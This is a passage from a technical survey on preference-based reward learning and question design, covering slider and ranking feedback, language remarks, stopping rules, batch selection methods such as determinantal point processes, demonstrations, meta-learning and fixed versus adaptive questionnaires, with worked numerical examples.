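A slider lets the teacher express how strongly they prefer one option. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, calls this scale feedback and compares it with weak comparisons, which are comparisons with an "about equal" button. In a simulated driving task with ten features, the two formats reached these alignment scores after 20 questions (1 means that the learned weights point in exactly the right direction):

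| Choice of questions | Weak comparisons | Slider |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Maximum regret | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Random | 0.64 | 0.75 |

In this simulation, random questions with a slider did almost as well as the best active questions without one. However, the simulated teachers could place the slider quite accurately, and all the methods did worse when Bıyık made the teachers' answers noisier.

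In two online studies, participants then taught a Fetch robot to serve a drink. They had to consider which drink the robot picked, how fast and how high it moved, which way a pan in front of it pointed, and whether the drink passed behind the pan or over it. They answered ten questions for each method, plus ten random slider questions used as a test.

The first study had 18 participants and directly compared active and random questions, both answered with the slider. Questions chosen by information gain led to better predictions of the test answers than random questions did (p < 0.001). Participants also rated the behaviour the robot learned from active questions higher, but this result was borderline (p ≈ 0.05). With only ten questions per method, the study shows that active selection can help early on, but not whether the advantage would last.

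The first study also compared the two formats using randomly chosen questions, and a second study with 14 participants compared them using questions chosen by information gain. The slider led to better predictions both times (p < 0.001), but the test answers also came from a slider, which may have favoured that format. Bıyık found no significant difference between the formats in participants' ratings of the robot's final behaviour.

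Participants in both studies found weak comparisons slightly but consistently easier than the slider (p < 0.01). They did not find the slider significantly more expressive, even though it gave the learner more information. A designer therefore has to weigh the slider's slightly harder questions against needing fewer of them.

### Rankings and groups

Ranking several options at once gives the learner more comparisons per answer. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, tested three formats that each introduce one new option per round:

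- Pairwise: the teacher compares the new option with the winner so far.
- Ranking: the teacher inserts the new option into an ordered list of all the earlier ones.
- Clustering: the teacher picks a single best option and sorts the others into groups, such as good and bad.

In simulations, ranking and clustering questions led to better options than pairwise questions after the same number of rounds, especially when answers were noisy. But this comparison assumes that every answer takes the same effort, and placing a job offer in a list of ten takes longer than comparing it with one other.

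Zintgraf and colleagues tested the formats under limited time by giving people one minute with each. They collected 50 responses through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The options were job offers that differed in salary, length of probation and days of working from home. Participants answered on behalf of an imaginary person whose preferences they had read about, so the researchers could calculate how good each job was for that person.

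Participants answered about 15 pairwise questions per minute, but only eight to ten ranking or clustering questions. All three formats led to jobs of similar quality. The extra information in each ranking seems to have roughly offset the extra time it took.

Participants' opinions of the formats did not match the effort each required. Most considered all three acceptable, and ranking got slightly more complaints about effort. Pairwise questions most often made people feel that the algorithm understood them. Even so, ranking was the format most people said they would want in a decision tool. Clustering was the least popular, although Zintgraf and colleagues had expected it to be the easiest. They suspect that people like ranking because it gives them more control and keeps earlier options in view.

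Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam also preferred ranking. They used the tool to choose among 75 traffic-light settings that differed on 11 measures of delay and queue length, and each decided when to stop. One answered 22 pairwise questions and 8 ranking questions, and the other answered 20 and 12. Both spent longer on whichever format came first, so their times are weak evidence of which format is faster. They independently chose the same setting when ranking but different settings when answering pairwise questions.

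### Saying what should change

In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) replace the comparison of two recordings with a spoken or written remark about one. The teacher watches one robot trajectory and asks for a change, such as moving farther from the stove. This halves the footage the teacher has to watch, and the remark identifies which feature matters.

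The learner first needs to connect words to movements. Hirota and colleagues trained neural networks on pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence describing how the two differ. The networks turn each trajectory and sentence into a list of numbers, so that adding the numbers for "move faster" to those for a trajectory gives the numbers for a faster one. The learner can then treat a teacher's remark as a comparison in which the teacher prefers an imaginary trajectory, improved as the remark suggests, to the one they watched.

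A teacher who mentions the stove could have mentioned speed or height instead, so more distance from the stove is probably the improvement they care about most. The learner therefore also assumes that the teacher would prefer the change they asked for to the ones they did not mention.

The team extended information gain to this format by choosing the trajectory for which a person's remark should give the most information about the reward. They ran three studies with a physical robot in a toy kitchen, each with ten participants. The same ten people took part in the first two. Learning from language raised participants' ratings of the result by 23.9% on average compared with learning from comparisons, and was 11.3% more time-efficient. Choosing the trajectories actively raised ratings by a further 8.31% compared with random selection.

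These results are encouraging but come from small groups. In the simulations, the comparison method chose its pairs at random, so those experiments don't show how well language would do against well-chosen comparisons. The language method also needs preparation that the comparison method does not. For the kitchen, the team collected 321 trajectories and nearly 500 sentences before anyone could start teaching. In the simulations, the trained networks matched a remark to the right direction of change about 85% of the time in one environment and 83% in the other.

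### How long an answer takes

A teacher's hesitation may also reveal the strength of a preference, at no extra effort to them. Psychologists often describe quick choices with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for the two options builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold for one of them. The bigger the difference in value, the faster the evidence builds up. In its simplest form, the model gives exactly the logistic curve for the choice, and for the average decision time it gives

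time = T × tanh(gap / 2) / (gap / 2)

Here T is the time the teacher needs when the two options are equally good, the gap is the difference in reward between them, and tanh is a curve that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. With a gap of 3, the teacher picks the better option in 95% of comparisons and takes about 60% of T. Doubling the gap to 6 raises accuracy only to 99.8% but cuts the time to 33% of T. Response times could therefore help most on easy questions, where the choice reveals little about how strong the preference is.

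The kidney studies give this idea some indirect support, since people took longer over one divisive pair when they departed from their usual choice. The simplest drift-diffusion model would predict the same average time for both answers from any one person. The difference might come from mixing people who found the pair close with people who did not, but it is still a reason to be wary of inferring a reward gap directly from response time.

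Response times also include time spent reading, moving the mouse and being distracted, so a slow reader could seem undecided about every question. A learner would at least have to estimate each teacher's usual pace, which would be harder for questions with long texts.

### When another question is not worth asking

As the learner becomes more certain, even its best question yields less information. At some point the teacher's effort is worth more than the answer. To find that point, Bıyık and colleagues give each question Q a cost c(Q), measured in bits, and choose the question with the highest net value:

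net value = information gain from Q − c(Q)

The learner stops asking when even the best remaining question has a negative net value. For example, if that question would yield 0.15 bits but carries a penalty of 0.2, its net value is −0.05.

The cost can be the same for every question or depend on its content. One of their versions makes a question cheaper when the two options differ mainly in one feature, since people may find such a question easier to interpret:

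c(Q) = ε − largest feature difference + second-largest feature difference

Here ε is a baseline level of effort, and the differences are absolute values. The formula assigns little effort to comparing two patients who differ only in years of waiting, and the full ε to comparing two who differ equally in waiting and dependents.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that this stopping rule is optimal. Answers to different questions partly overlap, so a set of answers can't contain more information than the sum of what each would give alone. If the burden of answering the best single question outweighs the value of its information, the same is true of any list of questions.

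Like the 2019 guarantee for information gain, this argument covers only questions fixed in advance. The four reward functions from the previous section show how an adaptive learner can do better. Suppose Question A is slightly noisier, so that 85% of the time the teacher picks the option their function favours, and A is worth 0.39 bits. Question B, which separates function 1 from the others, is still worth 0.41 bits, and so is a similar question that separates function 3. If every question costs 0.43 bits, the rule makes the learner stop before asking any.

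Suppose the learner asks A anyway. After "left" it asks B, and after "right" it asks the question about function 3. Either follow-up is worth 0.52 bits, so the two questions together yield 0.91 bits for a cost of 0.86. The rule would have stopped too early, though the loss here is tiny. In the 2022 thesis, Bıyık notes that choosing one question at a time by information gain can do much worse than the best adaptive plan in pathological cases.

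Setting the cost of a question is probably a bigger practical difficulty, since nobody knows how many bits of information a minute of someone's time is worth. Bıyık and colleagues chose the base cost by simulating 100 teachers and finding where learning levelled off, with the accuracy of the weights staying within 0.02 over three questions. They then tested the rule on 100 new simulated teachers, and it stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. This tuning requires the true weights, which are known in a simulation but not for a real person. The user study did not test the stopping rule.

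### Stopping once one option is good enough

Someone choosing between 15 suppliers may only need to find the best one. In *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026) describe ALEC, a method they designed for this purpose, which stops asking questions when choosing the current leader is unlikely to be a serious mistake. They apply it to the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a common decision-making technique in which people state how many times better one option is than another. These answers contain more information than simple choices, but comparing every pair among 15 options would take 105 of them.

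ALEC starts with enough comparisons to link all the options, directly or through others, and estimates a priority score for each option. It then pairs the current leader with the highest-ranked option that the leader has not yet been compared with. After every answer it recalculates the ranking, so the leader can change. Once the leader has been compared with every other option, ALEC moves on to the second-ranked one.

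Calvo Pascual and Mazurek assume that the logarithm of each answer equals the true difference between the two options plus random noise of constant size. Under this assumption, comparing two options directly reduces the uncertainty about their difference more than any other single question. The uncertainty behaves like the resistance of an electrical circuit in which every comparison is a wire with a resistance of 1. If three comparisons in a row are the only link between two options, the resistance between them is 3. A direct comparison changes a resistance R to R / (1 + R), so it lowers the resistance from 3 to 0.75.

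ALEC calculates the probability that each rival is better than the leader by more than some tolerance, such as 5%. It adds these probabilities and stops asking questions when the total is 10% or less. The total can overstate the chance that at least one rival is that much better, but it can't understate it if the assumptions about the noise are right. Because of the tolerance, the person doesn't need to settle which of two almost equal options is better.

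One example uses published judgments about how much people drink of seven beverages, which allow 21 comparisons. ALEC begins with six of them, and water is in the lead. The bound on the probability that some other drink is really first stands at 35%. Comparing water with tea lowers it to 14%, and comparing water with beer lowers it to 5%. ALEC can therefore stop after eight comparisons. (This example uses no tolerance and assumes fairly consistent answers.)

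The larger simulations covered problems with 7, 11 and 15 options and three levels of noise. With 15 options and 30 comparisons in total, ALEC found the best option in 82%, 68% and 56% of runs as the noise increased, against 74%, 61% and 44% for random selection. After 45 comparisons, its accuracy was 85.9% at the lowest noise level and 65.2% at the highest, close to the 85.5% and 67.5% reached with all 105. Updating the ranking after each answer, rather than keeping the initial order, helped with 15 options but made almost no difference with 7.

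Calvo Pascual and Mazurek tested the stopping rule on the problems with 11 and 15 options, allowing at most two extra comparisons per option after the starting set. The rule saved 11% to 36% of these extra comparisons. It stopped 28% to 70% of the runs, and the rest reached the limit without meeting the 10% target. In at most 9.5% of the runs it stopped, the chosen option was more than 5% worse than the best. When the learner started by assuming more consistent answers, that figure rose to about 17% at the highest noise level.

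The simpler policy of asking everyone a fixed number of questions, at least as many as the stopping rule needed on average, found the best option about as often as the stopping rule did. With the recommended settings, the stopping rule did significantly better in one of six scenarios and never did significantly worse. Its more dependable advantage is that it shows how uncertain the recommendation still is.

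The paper also offers a stricter certificate that does not rely on probabilities. If the leader wins every direct comparison by a large enough margin, and the full set of answers would be consistent enough, the leader is certain to come first in the full analysis. The condition is hard to meet. With 11 options, even a leader that people judge nine times better than every rival gets a certificate only if the answers are about three times as consistent as the usual standard requires. In the simulations, an option that won all its direct comparisons was the overall winner in 83% to 96% of runs, but the certificate covered at most 0.2% of such winners when there were 11 or more options.

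All of these answers came from simulations or published tables, and Calvo Pascual and Mazurek call a test with human decision makers the main next step. Near-ties are a particular reason to run one, because ALEC asks many of its questions about the leader and its closest rivals, which people find hardest to compare. Its model assumes that answers to these questions are no noisier than answers to any other, so a person who hesitates over close choices may need more questions than the simulations suggest.

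## Asking in batches and cutting the wait between questions

Choosing questions one at a time can leave the teacher waiting. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), 15 people taught a robot arm partly by answering 15 comparison questions each. The computer took about 45 seconds to produce each question, so each person waited roughly 11 minutes in total, and several complained about it.

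The delay comes from sampling and searching again after every answer. A second teacher can't shorten it, because the next question depends on the first teacher's answer.

### Building a question or taking one from a pool

A learner can build each question from scratch by adjusting the starting situation and every control action in both trajectories until the score stops improving. For a robot with seven controls that moves for 19 time steps, the learner has to adjust 2 × 7 × 19 = 266 numbers, plus the starting situation.

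The alternative is to choose from a pool of trajectory pairs generated in advance, like the 500,000 that Bıyık and Sadigh simulate once and reuse. Scoring time grows in proportion to the pool's size, and the learner can only ask questions that the pool contains. The trajectories don't have to be good. Random actions are enough if they cover the range of feature values, since a teacher can reveal a dislike of collisions by choosing between two bad drives.

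Bıyık and Sadigh timed a method that builds questions one at a time against methods that take ten at once from a pool:

| Simulated task | Built one at a time (seconds per question) | Batches of ten from a pool (seconds per question) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79 | 5.3–5.7 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 177 | 4.1–4.2 |
| Driving a car up a hill | 96 | 3.8–4.0 |
| Swimming | 189 | 3.8–4.1 |
| Tossing a capsule | 149 | 3.8–4.3 |

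A post by the Stanford AI Lab reports a speed-up of 15 to 50 times. The longer 2024 version, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, reports times of 36 to 146 seconds for built questions and about 3 to 4 seconds for batches. For a simulated Fetch robot reaching towards an object, building questions took so long that the researchers left that method out.

These comparisons change both the source of the questions and the number chosen together. The batch figures are the time for a whole batch divided by ten, so in 2024 the learner needed roughly 30 to 40 seconds per batch. Most of that work (drawing weights and scoring the pool) would be much the same for a single question, so taking questions one at a time from the pool would probably take around 30 seconds each. That is only slightly faster than the quickest built questions and about five times faster than the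 slowest. The rest of the speed-up comes from spreading the work over ten questions, so that the teacher waits half a minute once every ten questions instead of after each one.

### Why the ten best questions make a poor batch

Similar questions have similar scores, so a batch of the ten highest-scoring questions tends to contain near-duplicates.

The earlier example with four equally likely reward functions shows why the learner can't choose the best pair of questions from their individual scores. Question A separates functions 1 and 2 from 3 and 4, and yields 0.53 bits. A near-copy of A also yields 0.53 bits, and so does a new Question D, which separates 1 and 3 from 2 and 4. Asking A and its near-copy together yields only 0.74 bits, because the second answer mostly repeats the first, while asking A and D together yields 1.06 bits.

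Scoring whole batches would solve this, but there are too many to score. Even if the learner first cuts the pool to the 200 best questions, there are about 22 million billion ways to choose ten. Both papers therefore make the same first cut and then use a shortcut to pick questions that score well and differ from one another. They measure how different two questions are by the distance between their feature differences.

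| Method | How it picks ten of the 200 questions | Rank in the 2024 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Determinantal point process | Weighs scores and similarity in one formula | 1 |
| Successive elimination | Repeatedly drops the lower-scoring of the two closest questions | 2 |
| Simulated annealing | Searches by trial and error for the batch with the most joint information | 3 |
| Boundary medoids | Keeps only questions on the outer edge of the set, then clusters them as below | 4 |
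| Medoids | Forms ten clusters and takes the most central question in each | 5 |
| Greedy selection | Takes the ten highest scores | 6 |

The medoid methods choose the most central question in a cluster because the cluster's average may not match any pair of trajectories the robot could perform.

### Successive elimination, step by step

With the settings in both papers, one round goes like this:

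1. Draw 1,000 sets of weights from the current belief.
2. Score all 500,000 questions in the pool and keep the best 200.
3. Find the two questions in this set that are closest together, and drop the one with the lower score.
4. Repeat step 3 until ten questions remain.
5. Ask all ten, then update the belief with all ten answers.

Here is a smaller case with invented numbers, in which the learner has five questions and wants three:

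| Question | Difference in speed | Difference in distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| Q | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| R | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.47 |
| S | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.45 |
| T | −0.7 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

P and Q are the closest pair, so successive elimination drops P, the lower-scoring of the two. R and S are then the closest pair, and it drops S for the same reason, leaving Q, R and T. Greedy selection would have taken Q, P and R, the three highest-scoring questions. Successive elimination leaves out P, the second-best question, because it adds little to Q, and keeps T, the lowest-scoring question, because no other question resembles it.

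Swapping the two options in a question reverses the sign of every feature difference, so the distance measure can give a large distance between two versions of the same question. A careful implementation would also check the distance to the swapped version.

The highest-scoring question always survives because it never loses a comparison of scores. Bıyık and Sadigh use this to extend the guarantee for volume removal to batches. They assume pessimistically that the other nine questions contribute nothing, so the bound requires ten times as many questions. Removing 95% of the volume that the best adaptive strategy would remove then takes up to 30 times as many questions as that strategy uses, compared with three times for one-at-a-time selection. Greedy selection has the same guarantee and came last in the simulations, so the bound doesn't help in choosing between methods.

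### Determinantal point processes

A determinantal point process is a probability distribution over sets that favours sets with varied members. For a batch of two questions, with the usual settings, it gives

weight of the batch = q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the two scores, and s is the similarity between the questions, which is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart:

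s = exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

The constant σ sets how far apart two questions must be to count as different. With σ = 0.5, P and Q in the table have a similarity of 0.96 and a weight of 0.005. Q and R have a similarity of 0.02 and a weight of 0.060, which is more than eleven times as large despite R's lower score. For larger batches, the weight is the determinant of a matrix containing the scores and similarities of all the questions.

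Finding the batch with the highest weight exactly is NP-hard, so the learner starts with the best single question and keeps adding whichever question raises the weight most. This method can accept slightly less variety to include a much better question, whereas successive elimination uses the scores only to choose between two neighbours. Researchers can also adjust how much the scores count.

### How well batches work

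The 2024 simulations used 100 random reward functions for each of five tasks. The simulated teachers answered 60 questions, or 90 in the spacecraft task, and never made a mistake. The determinantal method learned the weights significantly faster than every other batch method in four tasks, and successive elimination did best in the spacecraft task. The batch methods' computing times differed by less than a second per question, so there is little reason to choose the simpler ones.

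Batches usually need more questions than one-at-a-time selection. In an artificial task where the features could take any values, Bıyık and Sadigh found that one-at-a-time selection needed the fewest questions, batches needed more, and random selection needed the most. In the spacecraft and tossing tasks, however, the one-at-a-time method performed poorly, probably because its search often got stuck on a mediocre question. Getting stuck this way is a weakness of building questions, so these results don't show that batches are better than adapting after every answer.

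Batches did far better than one-at-a-time questions for the same computing time. In the first four minutes of the 2024 version, the batch learner had time for more than 60 questions, while the one-at-a-time learner had time for one to six. Batches also beat random selection, which often chose redundant questions. But the teachers were simulated and answered instantly. If a person takes ten seconds per answer, each batch question takes about 13 seconds in total, and each question built one at a time takes at least 46. A batch learner could then ask three times as many questions and still finish sooner, although the teacher would have to answer all of them.

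Batch size determines how adaptive a method is, from fully adaptive with a batch of one to a fixed design with every question in a single batch. With 60 questions, a learner using batches of ten can adapt five times, compared with 59 times if it asks one question at a time. In a driving simulation, larger batches reduced computing time per question, but the learner learned less from each answer. Both papers used a fixed batch size. They suggest starting with small batches and making them larger over time, because the first answers are the most informative, but they did not test this.

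Batches also let several teachers answer at once, provided they want the same thing. Bıyık and Sadigh asked ten people 150 questions each about driving and another 150 about tossing, using successive elimination. The driving preferences were broadly alike, though one person preferred a collision to leaving the road. In the tossing task, people aimed for different baskets. Pooling their answers might have worked for driving, but for tossing it would have produced a reward function that didn't fit any one person's preferences.

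The learned driving looked sensible after about 70 questions, and the learned tossing after about 100. The study didn't test random or one-at-a-time questions, so it shows that batches can work with people but not how many answers batches save.

### Starting from a demonstration

Asking in batches shortens the wait between questions but doesn't reduce the number of answers needed, and may increase it. The learner can get by with fewer answers if it starts with a better estimate of the reward function. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan et al., 2019) proposed having the teacher first show the robot what to do, then using comparisons to refine what it learned. Bıyık and colleagues developed this idea further in the 2020 paper.

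A demonstration is a trajectory that the teacher produces, for example by steering the robot with a keyboard. It makes a set of weights more plausible if it earns a high reward under those weights:

starting belief in w ∝ exp(β × reward of the demonstrations under w) × original belief in w

The constant β controls how strongly demonstrations influence the learner, and it is only 0.02 in the experiments. Suppose two sets of weights are equally plausible, and a demonstration earns 60 points under one and 10 under the other. The first becomes exp(0.02 × 50), or about 2.7, times as plausible as the second, so its probability rises from 50% to 73%. The demonstration shifts the learner's estimate but leaves it uncertain, which makes sense when people are clumsy with the controls. People may also not want a robot to copy them. The paper cites earlier research suggesting that people prefer self-driving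 cars to drive more timidly than they do themselves.

Bıyık and colleagues argue that demonstrations should always come before questions, because a demonstration carries the same information whenever the teacher gives it, but the learner can target its questions better after seeing one. The proof is sound for a single question, but for a longer series it assumes that choosing the best next question each time also produces the best series, which isn't always true. Starting with demonstrations still seems sensible in practice.

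In simulation, one demonstration followed by ten questions taught the learner the weights as well as 30 questions alone did in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft task and 20 with a Fetch robot. Volume removal chose the questions in both conditions, so the saving of 10 to 25 questions comes from the demonstration. Three demonstrations were better than one for the spacecraft and, early on, for driving, but worse for the Fetch robot, where good demonstrations are harder to produce. Poor demonstrations make the learner assign high probability to the wrong weights, and it then needs extra answers to correct them.

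The 15 participants mentioned earlier taught a physical Fetch robot to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and keeping its arm low. Each used two systems, one that learned from five demonstrations and another that learned from one demonstration and 15 questions. They judged that the robot did the task better with the second system, and more of them wanted to use that system again (p < 0.05 for both). With demonstrations alone, the robot often didn't try to reach the goal. It had learned to put so much weight on avoiding the obstacle that it stayed away when the obstacle was closer than in training.

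Participants did not find the combined system significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), even though many struggled with the keyboard controls. The waiting probably cancelled out some of the benefit. The study supports adding questions to a demonstration, but it had no condition with questions alone, so the evidence that a demonstration reduces the number of questions needed comes only from the simulations.

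### Starting from earlier tasks

Prior knowledge can also come from other tasks. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) trains a neural reward model on comparisons from tasks a robot has already learned, then adapts the model to a new task. Someone who has taught a robot to open windows and drawers should need to answer fewer questions to teach it to open a door.

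The training aims for a model that adapts quickly, using a method called Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and Lᵢ(θ) for its prediction error on the comparisons from task i. A normal training step changes θ to θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ), a small move in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The method looks for the starting point that minimises

Σ Lᵢ(θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ))

This is the total error across the earlier tasks after a separate training step for each. The starting model may not be right for any task, but a few answers should correct it. Each time new answers arrive, the learner returns to the starting model and adapts it again using all the answers so far.

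Hejna and Sadigh tested the method on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They compared it with PEBBLE, an earlier method that also trains neural reward models on comparisons but starts without data from other tasks. PEBBLE had needed up to 50,000 answers for some tasks. With a twentieth as many answers, the new method solved almost all of six unfamiliar tasks with a success rate near 100%, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the same number. On three of the tasks, halving that number made almost no difference to the new method.

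Most of this saving comes from prior data. PEBBLE also uses several reward models to find informative questions, so selection alone can't explain the gap. Hejna and Sadigh's method selects the pairs on which several reward models disagree most. When they replaced this rule with random selection, performance fell on some tasks, especially opening a drawer, but hardly changed on others.

The prior data was also large, with 1.5 million comparisons across ten tasks (25 variations per task and 6,000 comparisons per variation). A computer answered them using known reward functions, so people didn't have to. For tasks without a known reward function, developers would have to get comparisons another way, for example by assuming that a robot trained for a task does it better than robots trained for other tasks. Hejna and Sadigh expect that starting from scratch would work better if the new task is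 very different from the old ones.

The new method was also compared with PEBBLE on a physical robot arm, using policies trained in simulation. In a reaching task, the arm ended an average of 5.6 to 6.1 centimetres from the target with the new method, against 10.5 to 12.9 with PEBBLE. In a pushing task, the block ended an average of 5.6 to 18.8 centimetres from its target, against 17.3 to 28. The new method was better in every case, but its averages still missed the paper's thresholds for success, 2.5 centimetres for reaching and 5 for pushing.

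Pairs chosen for disagreement again often looked nearly identical to human teachers, so Hejna and Sadigh added a "skip" button and mixed in more random questions. Four people then each gave 48 answers per method in a simulated reaching task, and the pretrained model did better than PEBBLE for all four. Each mistake matters more with so few answers, and performance began to drop when fewer than about 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true reward function.

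## Questionnaires fixed in advance, and how many questions adapting can save

A learner that asks all its questions in one batch can still choose them carefully. Market researchers have done this for decades in conjoint analysis, a survey method that estimates how much people value each product feature from their comparisons of whole products.

Robotics researchers mostly compare active learning with random selection. When active learning needs fewer questions, part of the saving may come from picking good questions and only the rest from adapting to the answers. Comparing active learning with a well-chosen questionnaire fixed in advance would separate the two effects.

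### Choosing a good fixed questionnaire

Suppose a survey has four questions in which to learn two weights, one for elderly dependents and one for years of waiting. The two patients in each question differ by one dependent and one year, and the respondent says how strongly they prefer one of them. Patient A always has the extra dependent, so the designer decides only who has waited longer. With +1 where A has more and −1 where A has less, three possible questionnaires are:

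| Questionnaire | Differences (dependents, waiting) | Information matrix | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | (1, 1) twice, (1, −1) twice | rows (4, 0) and (0, 4) | 16 |
| Lopsided | (1, 1) three times, (1, −1) once | rows (4, 2) and (2, 4) | 12 |
| Repetitive | (1, 1) four times | rows (4, 4) and (4, 4) | 0 |

With two features, the information matrix is 2×2, and each entry is a sum over all the questions. Each diagonal entry sums the squared differences in one feature, and both off-diagonal entries sum the products of the differences in the two features. The determinant is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the off-diagonal entries.

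In the repetitive questionnaire, A always has more of both features, so the answers depend only on the sum of the two weights and the determinant is zero. In the even questionnaire, the two features vary independently and the off-diagonal entries cancel out. Designers call this an orthogonal design, and they call a design balanced if every level of a feature appears equally often.

A design is D-efficient if it has a high determinant. Toubia, Evgeniou and Hauser explain in *Optimization-Based and Machine-Learning Methods for Conjoint Analysis* that maximising the determinant minimises the volume of the confidence ellipsoid, the region around the estimate that probably contains the true weights. That volume is inversely proportional to the square root of the determinant, so the lopsided questionnaire leaves a region about 15% larger than the even one. Orthogonal and balanced designs are the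 most efficient, where they exist.

All of this works before anyone has answered, because the matrix depends only on the questions. That changes when respondents simply choose an option. Under the logistic answer model, the designer has to multiply each question's contribution by

p(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the respondent picks the first option. The factor is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%, and it shrinks towards zero as the choice becomes predictable. But p depends on the respondent's weights, which are what the survey is supposed to find out.

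For example, a designer might guess that a dependent is worth 0.5 points and a year of waiting is worth 0.2. They might then ask respondents to choose between a patient with two extra dependents and a patient who has waited five extra years. Under the designer's guess, each advantage is worth one point, so the expected factor is 0.25. If a respondent actually gives 1.5 points per dependent, they pick the patient with dependents 88% of the time, and the factor drops to 0.105. The question then provides only 42% of the information the designer planned for.

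Designers therefore start from prior beliefs about the weights, sometimes based on a pretest, and look for pairs that should be close in total value, which market researchers call utility balance. This approach avoids pairs of identical options, which volume removal can select, because they have no feature differences and contribute nothing to the matrix. The ideal pair has large differences that cancel out, but it can still be hard to answer because the respondent has to weigh one large advantage against another.

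A fixed questionnaire uses one guess about preferences for everyone, so its questions are less suitable for respondents who differ from that guess. According to Toubia and colleagues, adaptive methods follow much the same principles as fixed designs but use each respondent's earlier answers to balance the next question. Adaptation should therefore help most when people's preferences vary a lot or when the designer knows little about them beforehand.

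### Planning for the least helpful answers

D-efficiency measures how precisely a survey estimates the weights. Vayanos and colleagues start from the decision instead, and look for the questions that lead to the best guaranteed recommendation. When all K questions have to be fixed in advance, their offline problem is

max over questions Q₁ … Q_K, min over answers a₁ … a_K, max over options x, min over weights w, of w · x

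Here w · x is the value of option x to a respondent with weights w. The designer first picks all the questions, and the respondent gives the least helpful answers possible. The designer then recommends an option based on those answers, and the weights turn out to be the worst for that recommendation among those that fit the answers.

Asking even one question can raise the guaranteed value. Suppose Policy X scores 1 for fairness and 0 for efficiency, and Policy Y scores the reverse. The respondent gives fairness a weight between 0 and 1, and efficiency gets the rest. Before asking anything, the designer can't guarantee a value above 0, because either policy might be worth 0 to this respondent. If the designer asks "X or Y?" and recommends the policy the respondent chooses, that policy must be worth at least 0.5 to them.

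In the online problem, the designer picks each question after seeing the previous answer, so the maximisations and minimisations alternate:

max over Q₁, min over a₁, max over Q₂, min over a₂, …, max over Q_K, min over a_K, max over x, min over w, of w · x

A fixed plan with ten questions gives every respondent the same ten. An adaptive plan also gives each respondent ten, but each question can depend on all the earlier answers. If every question has two possible answers, the plan can therefore contain up to 1,023 questions. A fixed plan is an adaptive plan that ignores the answers, so the best adaptive plan guarantees at least as much as the best fixed plan of the same length.

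Respondents also make mistakes. Vayanos and colleagues allow an answer to contradict the weights by a small margin and cap the sum of these margins over the questionnaire. The model therefore allows a respondent to pick the slightly worse of two similar options but rules out big mistakes.

Vayanos and colleagues prove that questions can't improve the worst-case guarantee if the designer may recommend any mixture of the options. In the example, an even mixture of X and Y is worth 0.5 whatever the respondent's weights are. Asking "X or Y?" doesn't raise this guarantee, because the respondent might value fairness and efficiency equally, and then nothing is worth more than 0.5. Most respondents would still benefit from the question, so the result mainly shows how pessimistic the criterion is. Vayanos and colleagues also study options that can't be mixed, and a version that minimises regret (the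 gap between the recommended option and the best one), to which this proof doesn't apply.

They tested both kinds of questionnaire on randomly generated problems. In the table, 0 is the value they could guarantee without asking any questions, and 1 is the value they could guarantee if they knew the weights.

| Number of questions | Optimised fixed set | Random fixed set | Adaptive questions | Random questions, same test as adaptive |
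|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

One optimised question gave a higher guarantee than ten random ones (0.62 against 0.56), before any adaptation. If adaptive questions had been compared only with random ones, all of this gain would have been attributed to adaptation.

Adapting the questions seems to add a good deal more, since three adaptive questions scored higher than ten fixed ones. The true gap is probably smaller than the table shows, however, because the fixed scores hold for every respondent the model allows, while the adaptive scores are only the lowest among 50 simulated respondents. Other respondents might have scored lower.

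The adaptive method is also a simplification, in that the learner looks only one question ahead because the full online problem is too hard to solve. This takes under a second, whereas an optimised set of ten fixed questions took over two hours to compute on average. The fixed set is computed before the survey starts, though, so the respondent doesn't have to wait for it.

Which method looks best also depends on the criterion. After ten questions, an earlier adaptive method, which represents the plausible weights with an ellipsoid, had a much lower worst-case guarantee than the robust method (0.50 against 0.91). But its recommendations were slightly better on average, with an average rank of 4.0 on the simulated respondents' true lists, against 4.3 for the robust method.

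Vayanos and colleagues then ran a simulation with 25 candidate policies for allocating housing, each described by 17 measures of fairness, effectiveness and simplicity. They built the policies from the records of 22,165 homeless adults and aimed to minimise regret. A single optimised fixed question again did better than ten random ones did on average. With adaptive questions, the learner found the best policy for each of the 50 simulated respondents within seven questions if they answered consistently. If they answered inconsistently, it always recommended one of their top six.

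### Reasons to fix the questions

Some surveys have no computer at hand. Outreach workers may interview people on the street with a paper form, and a printed questionnaire can't react to what they write down. (A form can include instructions such as "if yes, go to question 7", but covering ten fully adaptive questions would take those 1,023 entries.)

Researchers may also need every respondent to see the same questions, for instance in a controlled study. If two groups answer the same list, researchers can compare their answers directly. They might find, for example, that 60% of one group and 45% of the other chose the patient with more dependents. These percentages are no longer informative when an adaptive learner looks for evenly balanced questions. It keeps raising the number of years on the other side until the respondent wavers, so everyone ends up choosing dependents about half the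 time, however much they care about them. Researchers can still compare the fitted weights, but they have to trust the answer model.

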